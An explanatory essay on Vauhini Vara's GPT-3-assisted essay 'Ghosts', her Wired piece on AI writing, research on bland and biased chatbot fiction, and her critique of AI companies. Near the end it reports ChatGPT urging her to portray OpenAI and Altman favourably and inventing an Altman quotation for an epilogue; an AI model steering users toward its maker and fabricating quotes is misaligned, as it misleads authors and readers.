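# Vauhini Vara's second thoughts on writing with AI: "Confessions of a Viral AI Writer" (2023)

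## What was "Ghosts", and why did its success worry its author?

"Confessions of a Viral AI Writer" is an essay by the novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara, published in Wired magazine in September 2023. In it, Vara looks back on "Ghosts", her 2021 essay about her sister's death, which she wrote partly with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, so it can continue or answer a piece of writing. "Ghosts" appeared in The Believer, a literary magazine, more than a year before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Readers loved the essay, and Vara was both pleased and uneasy.

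Vara knew OpenAI before most of her readers did. *Journalism*, the list of work on her website, records nine years as a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, from 2004 to 2013, and a profile of Sam Altman, the future chief executive of OpenAI, for California Sunday in September 2017. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory that few people had heard of. Northup's *After working, writing with AI, Vara concludes only humans are human* reports a scene from that assignment, which Vara described in a lecture at Chautauqua, New York, in August 2023. She had sat in on a meeting between Altman and some entrepreneurs he had funded, and one of them asked when AI would start to replace human workers. Altman hedged at first, then said that horses had found slightly different work for a while, but "today, there are no more jobs for horses". Vara's first novel, *The Immortal King Rao* (2022), a finalist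 for the Pulitzer Prize, is about a technology executive who ends up at the head of a world government run by AI. She was therefore already familiar with worries about AI when she wrote to Altman, after OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, and asked him to let her try it.

### What GPT-3 did with a sentence

OpenAI gave Vara access to the Playground, a web page that was then invitation-only. In an interview with Literary Hub soon after ChatGPT's release, she said that she would type some text and press a button, and the program would continue it in a similar style. ChatGPT uses related models, but OpenAI trained it further to hold a conversation, and Vara thought this made it less effective at simply continuing a text.

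When Vara pressed the button, GPT-3 picked a likely next word for the text in the box, added it, and repeated the step with the longer text. It had no information about her or her family beyond what she typed, and it didn't learn from one attempt to the next. When she deleted a passage and started over, the result could improve only through a change in her own words or through luck, since the program chooses among likely words partly at random.

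Vara has given slightly different explanations of why she used AI to write about her sister's death. She told Literary Hub that she did not know at the start that she was writing an essay, and that she went in "less as a writer and more as just a person". Her account in De-Canon's *Artist Profile*, which accompanies a later reprint, sounds more deliberate: she recalls deciding early on that anything she published with AI would have to be partly about what it means for AI to be able to write. At an Internet Archive book talk, she combined the two explanations. As a business reporter, she had asked herself what the finished product would be, and her answer was a product that promises us words when we have none. So she looked for a subject on which she had none. Her sister had died in 2001, while Vara was in college, and in the nearly two decades since then she had never managed to write about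 it.

### Nine attempts

Vara's first sentence begins "My sister was diagnosed with Ewing sarcoma" and says that Vara was in her first year of high school and her sister in her third. Ewing sarcoma is a cancer that mostly affects children and young adults. GPT-3 continued the story with lacrosse practice and hospital visits. In its version, the sister goes into remission, the two girls play a season together, and the last line is "She's doing great now."

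"Its last line gutted me", Vara wrote in the Wired essay, in a passage that RealClearInvestigations' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023) excerpts. She concluded she would have to tell the program that her sister had died. From then on, she deleted what GPT-3 had produced, kept her own sentences, added to them, and pressed the button again. In print, "Ghosts" consists of nine numbered versions of the story, each with its own beginning by Vara and a new continuation.

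In the second version she added the death, four years after the diagnosis, and her own grief. GPT-3 described her as a runner who raised money for a children's cancer charity and had run in rain, in snow, in moonlight and with a cold. When the radio programme This American Life adapted the essay and asked her about this, Vara said she was not a runner. The end of the passage reads like the opening of a romantic comedy, with a large bearded stranger carrying a six-pack of beer.

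For the third story, Vara gave GPT-3 a place and a feeling. She wrote that she had spent the summer at home in Seattle and gone back to Stanford, where the campus was the same and she "felt like a ghost". GPT-3 produced its first lines that struck her as true: "I thought my body had died, without telling me." It went on, "I was practicing my grief." It then introduced another love interest, a man in a library who announces that he is in love with her.

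In her Wired account, Vara says the real change came at "the fourth or fifth attempt". In the fourth, she added only a brief mention that her sister used to appear in her dreams at night. GPT-3 responded with a sister who speaks but cannot be heard, and a narrator who goes to a therapist but does not want to feel better. In the fifth attempt in *Ghosts*, Vara (2021) wrote, "Here I should conjure my sister for you," and added that, though a writer, she had never been able to. GPT-3 gave the sister dark eyes and long thin fingers. Vara told This American Life that her sister did have both, though many sisters do. The same continuation then turns from the sister's appearance to the bereavement, which it describes as the feeling of having been born by mistake, so that a stranger would have to live in the narrator's place. The narrator says, "I was that stranger. I still am."

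After that, Vara began to describe her sister herself. The sixth version has her sister's loud laugh, her bossiness, her embarrassment about her broad nose, and then her body during the illness, with Vara's hand on the small of her back to push her up the hill from the beach where she wanted her ashes spread. The seventh has a childhood game of holding one's breath past cemeteries, which her sister no longer wanted to play once she was dying. GPT-3 responded to these with invented scenes between the two girls, including one about the sister's hand that Vara would later count among the best lines in the essay. In the eighth, it listed body parts that the narrator had lost, then kept repeating itself about a ghost in a spaceship hurtling through the universe. Such programs often fail this way, because once a phrase has occurred several times, the most likely continuation is the same phrase.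 Vara told This American Life that this part seemed most obviously the work of a machine, and also that grief had felt like that to her, a loop with no way out. Seeing it on the page was something of a relief.

Vara wrote almost all of the ninth version, which is matter-of-fact and has none of the first version's tentativeness. Her sister had left her a tape of advice, in a voice the illness had changed, and Vara has listened to it only a couple of times. The last paragraph lists what her sister taught her, such as how to lie to their parents believably. Vara had GPT-3 generate six pages of possible endings to the list. She picked one that reads "To do math. To tell stories." and closes the essay with "Once upon a time, she taught me to exist."

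### Whose words, and whose essay?

A short introduction to "Ghosts" explains who wrote what. Write or Die's *Vauhini Vara*, a 2025 interview, quotes the rule: "I authored the sentences in bold and GPT-3 filled in the rest." Vara and her editor added some paragraph breaks and shortened a few of the stories but otherwise left the program's text alone, so the introduction warns of "inconsistencies and untruths." Readers can see which sentences a person wrote, which is a good deal more than most later writing with AI has offered them. The introduction doesn't address how Vara chose among the program's passages, and the six pages of endings show that this choice could matter a lot. A writer who picks one passage out of dozens shapes the text even if she doesn't change a word of it.

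In the introduction, Vara also explains why the later versions are better. Her first sentence about the death was rote, and GPT-3's continuation was full of clichés. As she tried to write more honestly, its responses seemed to become more honest too. "Candor, apparently, begat candor," she writes. This is plausible even if the program has no capacity for honesty, because it continues a text as the kind of writing the text resembles. A flat opening about a sister with cancer could belong to a student's application essay or a charity newsletter, so GPT-3 continued it as one. An opening that admits to feeling like a ghost resembles the kind of memoir in which people write about loss well. Still, the evidence for steady improvement is nine printed passages and Vara's own judgement, and the eighth passage is partly a malfunction.

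Vara sees the form as a way of taking the story back. She told the audience at Chautauqua that she was asserting her own consciousness "by writing against what GPT-3 has produced", and that by the end "I've taken control of the narrative". Northup reports that the program wrote just three sentences of the final piece, but this is true only of the ninth version. The earlier ones contain whole paragraphs by GPT-3. The general claim still holds, because her part grows while the program's shrinks, and no program could have guessed the material she adds at the end (the tape, the lessons).

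It is harder to say that she did it alone, and she hasn't said so. On This American Life she resisted the satisfying conclusion that she had never needed the AI. In the interview *Processing* (2025) she went further, allowing that one could easily argue the model had helped her write better, because its falsehoods pushed her to write something truer. She doubted that she could have used it this way twenty years earlier, when she was just starting out. The experiment therefore shows what a practised writer with a strong sense of what had really happened could get out of a program that kept getting it wrong.

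The AI wrote the last three sentences of "Ghosts". Vara said at Chautauqua that they sounded nothing like a human, and that she had kept them as a joke the AI could never understand. Few people seem to have noticed the joke, and the editor who presented the story on This American Life thought the last sentence was pretty good writing. Vara later thought the ending was ambiguous, because giving a machine the last word may suggest that the author thinks the machine deserves it. When she reprinted "Ghosts" in her book *Searches* (2025), she cut the AI's text from the ninth version and ended with her own words.

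### A success she could only partly claim

The Believer's *Vauhini Vara* page dates "Ghosts" to 9 August 2021. Longform, a site that recommended magazine articles, picked it within three days. The 2021 blog essay *The automatic muse* called it one of the most remarkable pieces of writing its author had read that year, and compared GPT-3 to W. B. Yeats's wife, whose automatic writing gave the poet metaphors for his late poems. This American Life broadcast its version in December, and the novelist Alexander Chee chose the essay for *The Best American Essays 2022*. Khosla, in *Why Vauhini Vara Used ChatGPT to Write a Book About Big Tech*, later called it "the first ever viral AI essay".

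Teachers also used "Ghosts" in their classes. The American University in Cairo opened its common reading programme with it in autumn 2022, and the university's *Previous Readings* presents the piece as "a collaboration" between Vara and the AI. Shelby Hinte, who interviewed Vara for Write or Die, has taught the essay more or less since she first read it, and asks her students to write the thing that is too hard to write.

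The grief in "Ghosts" moved most readers. People who had lost someone wrote to Vara, and some told her it was the best expression of grief they had read. Luca Messarra, who moderated the Internet Archive talk, said somebody had recommended it to him while he was in mourning. The reader who chose it in Personal Anthology's *‘Ghosts’ by Vauhini Vara* thought the AI's contribution was not good "in any conventional sense", and that the real story was the one off the page, of a woman working her way towards some kind of healing. But others wrote to Vara predicting a future in which writers would collaborate with AI.

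Credit was one of several reasons for her discomfort. In a December 2023 lecture, which Ohio State University reported, she said that "Ghosts" had been by far the best received thing she had written up to then, and that she was ambivalent about it because "on an artistic level, I could only take partial credit for the piece". By then she had gone back to writing without AI.

Vara also worried that readers had missed half of what she meant. She thought the essay showed both that a model could capture something of grief and that it failed to express hers, and she considered the second point a critique. At the Internet Archive talk, she said that many admirers just thought it was cool that a writer was collaborating with an AI model, and "that unsettled me". She has a point, since her 2021 introduction already describes technological capitalism as slowly suffocating the writer's craft. But she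 also calls GPT-3's work astonishing there and admits that she found the program irresistible, and the essay itself ends on the program's words, so readers who came away enchanted were partly following her lead.

That made the enthusiasm hard to disown. Vara's name was now attached to the most persuasive example of literature written with AI, while OpenAI was turning from a laboratory into a business. A month before the Wired essay came out, she told the audience at Chautauqua of her worry that people had come to see her as "some kind of evangelist for AI literature."

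## What does "Confessions of a Viral AI Writer" say about machine prose?

"Confessions of a Viral AI Writer" ran in Wired's October 2023 print issue. Vara's website lists it as a reported essay about how AI is changing literature. According to Longreads, a site that recommends long magazine pieces, it covers why she tried GPT-3, what she learned from "Ghosts" and from trying Sudowrite (a company that sells AI software to fiction writers), where AI falls short as literature, and what may happen to language in the hands of Big Tech. This account of its argument is based on published excerpts and on her lecture and interviews from that time. Her later restatements are marked as such.

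Vara's argument is closer to the opposite of what *Excellent Case Study on AI* (2024), an admiring post on the blog Words on the Line, takes from it. The post says her article shows AI to be "a revolutionary and inevitable way of writing". That reading is understandable, because Vara concedes a great deal to AI.

### The hand at the red light

In the passage that Longreads excerpts, Vara writes, "In my opinion, GPT-3 had produced the best lines in 'Ghosts'." The line she picks out follows her own sentences about the beach where her sister wanted her ashes spread. GPT-3 continued with the two sisters driving home and stopping at a red light, where the older one takes the narrator's hand. It then wrote that this was the hand her sister had held in the car, "the hand I write with, the hand I am writing this with."

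The sentence mentions the same hand three times, moving from the moment in the car to the habit of writing to the writing of these words. In "Ghosts", Vara wrote about how she could not reconcile the person who had lived alongside her sister with the person left behind, and the hand belongs to both. GPT-3, she writes, "made physical the fact of that impossibility". She had often heard that AI could never write quite like a human because it has no body, yet she found this sentence "as nuanced and profound a reference to embodiment as I'd ever read".

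This is a strong reply to the crude form of that claim. A program without hands can produce a fine sentence about a hand because people with hands wrote the text it learned from. Writers have long referred to the hand that is writing, as Keats did in the fragment that begins "This living hand". Vara had also given GPT-3 much of the material, since she had just written about her own hand on her sister's back. GPT-3 moved the touch to the car and had the sister touch Vara instead.

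Yet the sentence is untrue of both GPT-3, which had no hand, and Vara, who did not write it. The scene it describes never happened either. In *The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers*, a chapter of her 2025 book *Searches* that reworks the Wired argument, Vara says that she remembers no such moment and can't easily imagine one, since she and her sister "were never so sentimental". She suspects that this is why the line attracted her: "It was a kind of wish fulfillment."

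### Writing from where one stands

Vara thinks a model can't do what a writer does, even if it can write the best lines in an essay, because of what she believes writing is for. In the passage that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* quotes from the Wired essay, she says that for her, as for the novelist Zadie Smith, to write is to try to "clarify what the world is like from where I stand in it".

Smith's version comes from a 2007 essay, "Fail Better". She sees style as the trace that a writer's way of being in the world leaves on the page, "the only possible expression of a particular human consciousness", rather than as icing on a plain cake. A writer who wants better sentences therefore has to refine the consciousness as well as the words. In the book chapter, Vara adds an example from Proust. The narrator of *Swann's Way*, as a boy, is riding in a coach along a winding road when he sees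 three distant steeples that seem to keep changing places. He feels a delight he can't explain, borrows a pencil, and writes a page about them. Afterwards he is so happy that he sings at the top of his voice, like a hen that has just laid an egg. The example fits Smith's idea because the movement he describes could be seen only from where he sat.

Vara argues that a language model has no perspective of its own to express. It takes in billions of words and produces an imitation, and "Nothing about that process reflects an attempt at articulating an individual perspective." She later told Khosla that a model isn't addressing anyone either, because it has no understanding of whom it is talking to. She credits this point to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper, which argued that people read communication into such text because they assume a mind like their own produced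 it.

The part of her claim about the addressee is too strong. A chatbot will explain a fever one way to a worried parent and another way to a doctor, so it must pick up something about who is asking. But it has no stake in the exchange, and no life in which the thing it describes took place. The first half of her claim holds up better for "Ghosts", where GPT-3, which had no way to observe the world, invented lacrosse practice and charity runs with equal assurance.

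### What does the reader lose?

This explains why Vara would not want a program to write for her. It is less clear why a reader should mind, particularly since Vara herself was the reader most moved by the line about the hand.

Vara gave her best answer two years later, in Hassanwalia's interview *A History Of The Internet, Told Through Human Emotion*. She said that writer and reader usually make meaning together, but with AI text the reader makes all of it. Her example was the ghost in the spaceship. Someone at OpenAI had told her that the loop was only a glitch. Reading grief into it still satisfied her as a reader, "but it's not satisfying to me as the author," she said.

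This is honest, and it concedes a lot. If a glitch can satisfy a reader who knows that it is a glitch, then the missing standpoint doesn't lessen what she feels, but it does leave her without a writer on the other side. Vara told Hassanwalia that when she read Arundhati Roy's memoir, she knew Roy had constructed the person on the page, but the two of them were still in dialogue through the book. With ChatGPT, Vara says, the party on the other side is OpenAI.

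In a memoir, a reader who takes the hand line as testimony is misled about two sisters. The bold type in "Ghosts" guards against that. In a novel, nobody expects the red light to have existed, so a reader loses only the knowledge that some person judged this to be how it would feel. Even that may survive if the writer keeps the line because it strikes her as right. The hand scene never happened, but Vara did wish for it, and she kept it in the essay.

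In a later Literary Hub podcast, *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, Vara's friend the novelist Karan Mahajan imagined two books under her name, one by her with a weak plot and one by a machine with a flatter voice and a better story. He thought he might choose the machine's. If she used AI to patch sections she didn't care for, he said, he wouldn't know, "and maybe I wouldn't care". Vara replied that changing a book's style changes the rest of it too, because the choice of words is tied to who is narrating and to whom. Her reply persuasively describes how good novels work, but it doesn't quite answer Mahajan's point about what readers notice.

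### Her father's village

Vara's other answer is that a model gives readers a skewed view of the world. At Chautauqua, she disagreed with people who describe AI as representing all of human consciousness. She said that the eight billion consciousnesses on earth are not equally represented in it, and that white men in the United States and Britain are overrepresented.

Northup reports that Vara had tried this out on her own material. The hero of *The Immortal King Rao* is born in 1950s India to a family of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, which brands them "untouchable". Vara's own family is Dalit. To write the early chapters, she had gone to her father's village and interviewed relatives and neighbours. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the novel was out, and it readily set the same scene for her. It got the history wrong, left out what life there was like for a Dalit, and stereotyped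 the village. She concluded that the product lacks a single human consciousness and "also presents a warped version of the world".

One writer's trial with one village is weak evidence, but researchers have since run a similar experiment on a large scale. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and compared the characters with the census. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, when they asked for the characters' caste, the share from the more privileged "general" castes was 54 percentage points above those castes' share of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story helped in some states and overcorrected in others, but in Uttar Pradesh it still left an excess of up to 43 points. Muslims, about 14% of Indians, hardly appeared. Seth and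 colleagues suspect that the model turns a group's modest lead in the training text into near-total dominance in the stories, in which case adding more varied text would not be enough to correct the bias. They offer this as a conjecture because OpenAI does not publish the training text.

Newer models still have this problem. In *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete a sentence about who the sewage cleaner is, and it often answered "Dalit". Prompts with Dalit names produced stories about dirt and danger, or occasionally an inspiring story about overcoming hardship.

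This complaint is in some tension with the one about standpoint. A program that describes Indian villages as outsiders and the upper castes see them has a slant, even if it has no self. A company could in principle correct a slant with better data or a better prompt, but no amount of data about Dalit villages would give the program a childhood in one. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, bring the two complaints together. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with a prompt that specified only the nationality and the length. Most had the same plot, in which somebody in a small town, often just back from the big city, revives the town's traditions and saves it, usually by organising an event. The Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, and the Ghanaian story they describe had elders and traditional dances.

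Rettberg and Wigers observe that any one of these stories seems to be about a specific person in a specific place, and that the illusion breaks only when one reads them together. That helps with the puzzle of the hand line, because someone who reads one such sentence may not notice the repetition that appears across a thousand, where the same village keeps coming back. The prompt was very bare, though, and a person asked for "a potential Norwegian story" might also write about a fjord, whereas Vara gave GPT-3 far more to work with.

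### Why chatbots write blandly

When Vara wrote for Wired, most people knew AI prose through ChatGPT, which she thought was a worse writer than GPT-3. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, quote her description of its voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Great fiction, she says, has none of these qualities in its characters, plots, style or endings. Her description of ChatGPT was fair, but the rule is too neat for literature, since Jane Austen's characters are often polite and her endings are happy. Vara recalls that when she pointed out ChatGPT's clichés, it gave her different ones. She also gave Sudowrite the premise of one of her published stories, about an alcoholic woman who has vomited somewhere in her house and can't remember where. Vara had written it as dark comedy, but in Sudowrite's version the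 woman resolved to clean up her act and "find a way to make it right again".

Sil Hamilton, then a researcher at McGill University, told her that the cause was probably ChatGPT's training to follow instructions. He said OpenAI wanted it to sound "very corporate, very safe, very AP English" (AP English is an advanced course in American high schools). Joanne Jang, who managed model behaviour at OpenAI, agreed that a good chatbot's purpose was to follow instructions, but dismissed his account of how this affected the prose.

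Training could cause this. Developers start with a program that only continues text, as GPT-3 did. They fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of good answers to requests. Then they give it pairs of answers, marked to show which one people preferred, and adjust it towards the preferred ones. A slight preference can have a large effect at this stage. Suppose the program is equally likely to write either of two endings, and raters prefer the tidier one by three to two. In the standard mathematics of the method, training multiplies the odds of the tidy ending by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where β sets how closely the program must stick to its earlier behaviour. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Real training rarely reaches this limit exactly, but the stranger ending can nearly disappear even though two in five raters preferred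 it.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in OLMo, a model whose developers publish each stage of its training. The researchers cut off 3,023 New Yorker stories partway through, had each version of the model continue them, much like the task Vara gave GPT-3, and compared the results with what the human authors had written next. A separate program labelled the main emotion of each sentence.

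| Share of sentences | Human authors | OLMo before chatbot training | OLMo after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | about 20% | about 47% | about 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | about 21% | about 33% | about 13% |
| Neutral | about 29% | about 13% | about 45% |

The untrained version is melodramatic, and its style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did. This fits the GPT-3 of "Ghosts", which produced romantic comedy and spaceships as well as the passage about the hand. After the training, variation in style fell to about half the human level, and the stories moved from topic to topic in more even steps. Li and colleagues considered whether the training might have the same effect as an editor. They doubt it, because the model went from more emotion than the human stories to less, and because its stories ended up far from those in the New Yorker, which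 are professionally edited. They did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat, and they can't tell which part of the training data was responsible.

Hamilton has since looked for the source himself. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts that asked for little more than a story. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and more than half had a lighthouse. Such words are rare in published novels and uncommon even among the stories in OLMo's chatbot training data, where 3,053 out of 78,958 contained one. The share was higher in the later training stages that push the model towards preferred answers. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, both common in those training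 stories, and settle on whatever is safest. That would support Hamilton's "very safe" remark to Vara, but they leave testing it to future work.

Not every measurement shows this flattening. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that models trained on preferences produced creative writing with more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than models without that training. It also found more variety of meaning, on a measure that takes quality into account and so gives little credit for varied but rambling text. The case for flattening is strongest when models are compared with good human fiction, which is the comparison Vara had in mind.

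Vara has never thought that the blandness was inevitable. She told Khosla that the optimism that grated on her is not inherent to language models. Companies designed it in when they turned the models into products, much as her bosses in customer service jobs had told her to keep a positive attitude. A company could presumably train a ruder, stranger chatbot, but it would still be writing about the car without having been in it.

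## What does she hold against the selling of AI as a creative aid, and what of her own part?

In 2020 James Yu, a fiction writer himself, and Amit Gupta founded Sudowrite, the company whose software made Vara's alcoholic heroine seek redemption. In May 2023 Yu announced Story Engine, which he said would let authors "collaborate with AI" on an entire novel. According to Gizmodo, the company's tutorials showed how to get plot points, character arcs, themes and even characters' names from it.

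### A novel in a weekend

In *Introducing* (2023), a notice to subscribers, Sudowrite promised to take them "from idea to novel in days". Some testers had told the company they wrote a whole novel in a weekend. A reporter tried this for The Verge's *I tried the AI novel-writing tool everyone hates* (2023), paying for 90,000 words of generated text on a Saturday morning. By Sunday afternoon the reporter had a cyberpunk novella of about 22,500 words, well short of a novel. The reporter found it better than expected and wrote, "I'm not sure how I feel about it."

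Many published authors had firm views. In the book chapter that reworks the Wired argument, Vara quotes a tweet by the novelist Rebecca Makkai: "Fuck you and your degradation of our work." File 770's *Pixel Scroll 5/23/23* (2023) reported that S. B. Divya, a science fiction writer who had promoted Story Engine on Twitter, was leaving the site. In *Fiction writers are piling into AI*, a later interview with Yu, Copple reports that Yu received death threats. Yu also told Copple that more people signed up during the backlash than ever before, but gave no figures.

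Vara joined a Slack group for fans of the product to learn what they saw in it. She found hobbyists, fan fiction writers and a few published genre authors, who felt under attack and thought the outrage was classist, maybe even ableist. Elizabeth Ann West, who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* spin-offs for a living and was then on Sudowrite's payroll, was "PROUD to be a criminal against the arts" if it meant that people of all abilities could write the book they had dreamed of. A mother who disliked the stories in bookstores was using the software to invent an adventure for her son. Vara began to suspect that tools sold to writers might appeal more to people who think of themselves as readers and want a story nobody has written for them.

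Yu's current account of his customers doesn't quite match this. He describes two large groups. One writes for romance readers who get through several books a day and, he says, don't care whether AI is involved. These writers check what is selling on Amazon that week and generate whole novels as fast as they can. "It's like fast fashion," he says. The other group uses the software to develop characters and talk through plot problems, and puts hardly any generated words into the final manuscript. Yu now tells authors not to expect a "push-the-button get-a-novel machine", a more modest pitch than he made in 2023. The mother fits neither group, though she could get a bedtime story from an ordinary chatbot.

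### After friendship, language

Vara mainly objects to the companies, not the hobbyists. Longreads, in its 2023 notice of the Wired essay, says she warns that Big Tech will swallow language, just as it has transformed friendship and community. She later told Hassanwalia that the companies "hurt us because they help us." In her view, each one promises people something and profits by extracting the same thing from them. Google offers information and collects it. Meta promises to connect people and profits from knowing who is connected to whom. OpenAI offers language and can use what people type into ChatGPT to improve its models unless they opt out.

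The parallel understates the problem with OpenAI. People had to join Facebook before Meta could learn about their friends, whereas much of the text used to train a model comes from writers who never signed up for anything. Vara had written more than five hundred articles for the Wall Street Journal, whose owner, News Corp, licensed its papers' articles to OpenAI in May 2024. The deal could be worth $250 million over five years, part of it in credits for OpenAI's technology. When Vara asked the reporters' union what rights she had over her articles, its executive director replied that if the deal covered everything, OpenAI could use anything under her byline, and that she had probably signed those rights away when the paper hired her.

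Thomas Rabe, head of the publishing group Bertelsmann, has suggested that authors could train AI on their own past books. Vara points out that one writer's lifetime output is far too small to build a model from, so even a model fine-tuned on her own prose would first have to learn from other people's.

She also worries about how the products change people's own language. Her father once had ChatGPT edit an email to her on how to write about people's struggles. He had written, "Then only you can produce great work." ChatGPT changed "then only" to "only then", although his version is standard Indian English. He seemed to feel that ChatGPT helped him express himself, but she thought the original sounded much more like him. A human copy editor in New York might well have made the same small correction, but ChatGPT can make it in millions of people's emails at once.

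The companies' vocabulary bothers her as well. At the Internet Archive talk she said that nobody claims to have collaborated with Amazon to buy toothpaste, and that "collaboration" makes a product seem human and so easier to trust. She made a similar point in Open Magazine's *A Journalist Reveals the Power and Danger of Technology* about "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. The word suggests a person not in their right mind rather than a faulty product. Vara prefers to say that she "uses" AI products, but in April 2025 she described "Ghosts" to Robbins, in *Writing in the Age of AI*, as "a kind of duet between myself and this language model".

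Vara thinks even predictions about AI can serve the companies. At a panel reported by PEN America (2026), she compared their talk of an inevitable AI future to the Spanish colonists' claim that God had given them authority over the people of Latin America. She argued that both groups were trying to bring about a future by declaring it. The comparison fits the companies' rhetoric, but it leaves out the military force the Spanish also used.

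### "Democratization" and the courting of artists

West defends Sudowrite as technology companies often defend their products, by saying that it democratizes an activity once reserved for a few. Vara told Khosla that people who run or invest in these companies mostly say this in good faith, and that ChatGPT and Google do offer many people something useful. But she objects that much greater wealth and power go to whoever controls the product. A flattering word like "democratize" also helps a company, whether or not its executives believe it. Her example of a different arrangement is Wikipedia, which anyone can read or edit and where no owner profits from users' personal information. She admits that its contributors are still disproportionately white, male and English-speaking.

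Vara told Khosla that she couldn't see AI-written novels being much of a market for a company like OpenAI. She guessed that it courts writers and filmmakers because they have cultural standing and have been among its loudest critics, but said she didn't know how the companies would answer.

She relied mainly on one conversation. In August 2024 Jay Dixit, a former journalist on OpenAI's community team, emailed her to say that "Ghosts" had moved him and "could be an inspiring example for other writers". On a video call, she asked him why the team was approaching artists and educators rather than, say, physicists. "Physicists already use it," he said. Many artists were sceptical and avoided it, and he thought they risked being left behind. Her first reaction was to scoff, because a hired propagandist would say exactly that. Then she conceded that he wasn't lying about the risk.

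Dixit's answer fits Vara's guess, but it also fits ordinary marketing, in which a company targets people who aren't yet customers. He also told her he wanted authors to help with product development. Yu's experience supports her on one point. He told Copple that the big laboratories train their models for coding, emails and reports, which makes them worse at fiction, and Sudowrite has built its own model, Muse, partly to undo this. If OpenAI wanted novelists mainly for their subscriptions, it would presumably have made its models better at fiction.

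### The case for using the tools

When critics say that technology companies exploit people, the companies answer that nobody has to use their products. Vara told Kirkus Reviews that they say so "fairly reasonably", and she counts herself among the willing users. Google has kept her search history since 2005, and she has never turned the feature off because she likes having the record. According to City AM's *Searches* (2025), she also thinks Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, deserves more credit for pointing out how much control people have over what the company collects.

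She thinks this reply is half of the truth and the exploitation is the other half. One could add that the reply covers only customers. Vara can stop using ChatGPT whenever she likes, but she could not remove her five hundred articles from the News Corp deal.

Her answer to the charge of ableism is less convincing. At the Internet Archive talk, she said that instead of giving people software that writes like an American office, the culture could learn to value the way they already write. This would help her father, whose English needed no correcting, but it does much less for someone whose disability makes it exhausting to get a story down. On the mother with the bedtime story, Vara said in The Nod's *Yes, AI is coming for everything, but Vauhini Vara says don’t panic* (2025) that one has to ask "what cost goes along with that". The article gives Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for a ChatGPT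 query, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for about two minutes. One story therefore uses very little energy, so her argument has to depend on the effect of millions of people doing the same.

She has been more generous about her father's other experiments. He once sent her a ChatGPT haiku about the mangoes he grows in Florida, with the note "My Haiku poem!" The haiku used the word "delight" twice, and she tried to decide whether the repetition was clumsy or clever before realising that her opinion didn't matter, because it was his poem.

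Like the hobbyists, the novelist Christopher Sorrentino, who has published seven books, sees value in the tools. His essay *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (The Yale Review, June 2026) argues that language models enabled him to write fiction again. He had abandoned one novel and was working without pleasure on another, and he thought both were competent but stale. In 2022 he started playing with InferKit, a program that continued whatever he typed, as GPT-3 had for Vara. It produced looping, absurdly over-precise prose of a kind he admired in Thomas Bernhard, and it made him laugh at his desk.

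Sorrentino's method is laborious. For one story, he suggested to GPT-4 that eight people might enter a dining room and choose their seats according to various criteria. It wrote about four hundred words, and he asked for variations until he had about twenty versions. He then chose eight and revised them line by line. For another story, about a company town where husbands rule their wives, he used GPT-2, an older and cruder model, because its mistakes were more interesting. In the middle of some dialogue, it mentioned a new character called Lance. Sorrentino asked for more, and Lance became an absent figure who affects the lives of at least four characters. The finished story is about twenty pages long, and his exchanges with the program run to more than eighty.

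This is close to what Vara did in "Ghosts", but she was writing about her real sister and had to counter the program's errors, while he was writing fiction and could keep any he liked. His essay is good evidence that a skilled novelist can use a language model without handing over the work, although we can't judge the quality of the stories from his renewed pleasure.

It does little to answer Vara's complaint about the companies, and Sorrentino doesn't claim otherwise. He says that worries about piracy, environmental damage and the degrading of art are not frivolous, and that nothing has persuaded him they are false. But he likes GPT-2, which suggests an alternative that Vara would probably accept. OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, so a writer can run it at home without paying the company or sending it any text. Vara has said that a university or a person in a basement could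 build a language model, and that she objects to the ones big companies sell.

### Showing the book to ChatGPT

Vara examines her own part most fully in *Searches*, published in April 2025. The book reprints "Ghosts" with her new ending, alongside other experiments such as a chapter made of her Google searches and another of her Amazon reviews. Chapters of memoir and reporting run between these pieces. When her editor, Lisa Lucas, wondered what would happen if she showed the book to ChatGPT, Vara's immediate reaction was "one of horror and disgust", as she told Khosla.

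She changed her mind because she was already using the book to test how far she was complicit in the power of technology companies, and giving her work to ChatGPT seemed "almost the most extreme possible manifestation of that". She had finished the other chapters by then, and she fed them to the chatbot two at a time, pretending to want advice. She described this to PEN America as a performance that would show how these products and people can manipulate each other. She did it several times, and the conversations turned out much the same.

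ChatGPT was warm and encouraging, and its suggestions would have made the book kinder to the industry. In a 2026 questionnaire for Longreads, Vara says it tried to persuade her to write more positively about OpenAI and Altman, whom it suggested calling "A visionary and a pragmatist". It also wrote an epilogue with a made-up quotation in which Altman said AI could give people "the tools to explore our humanity in ways we never imagined". Robbins, who interviewed Vara for the Chicago Review of Books, knew the quotation was fake but told her she found the epilogue lovely anyway. Vara told *Processing* that she had been "disgustedly delighted" by how much the program revealed about itself.

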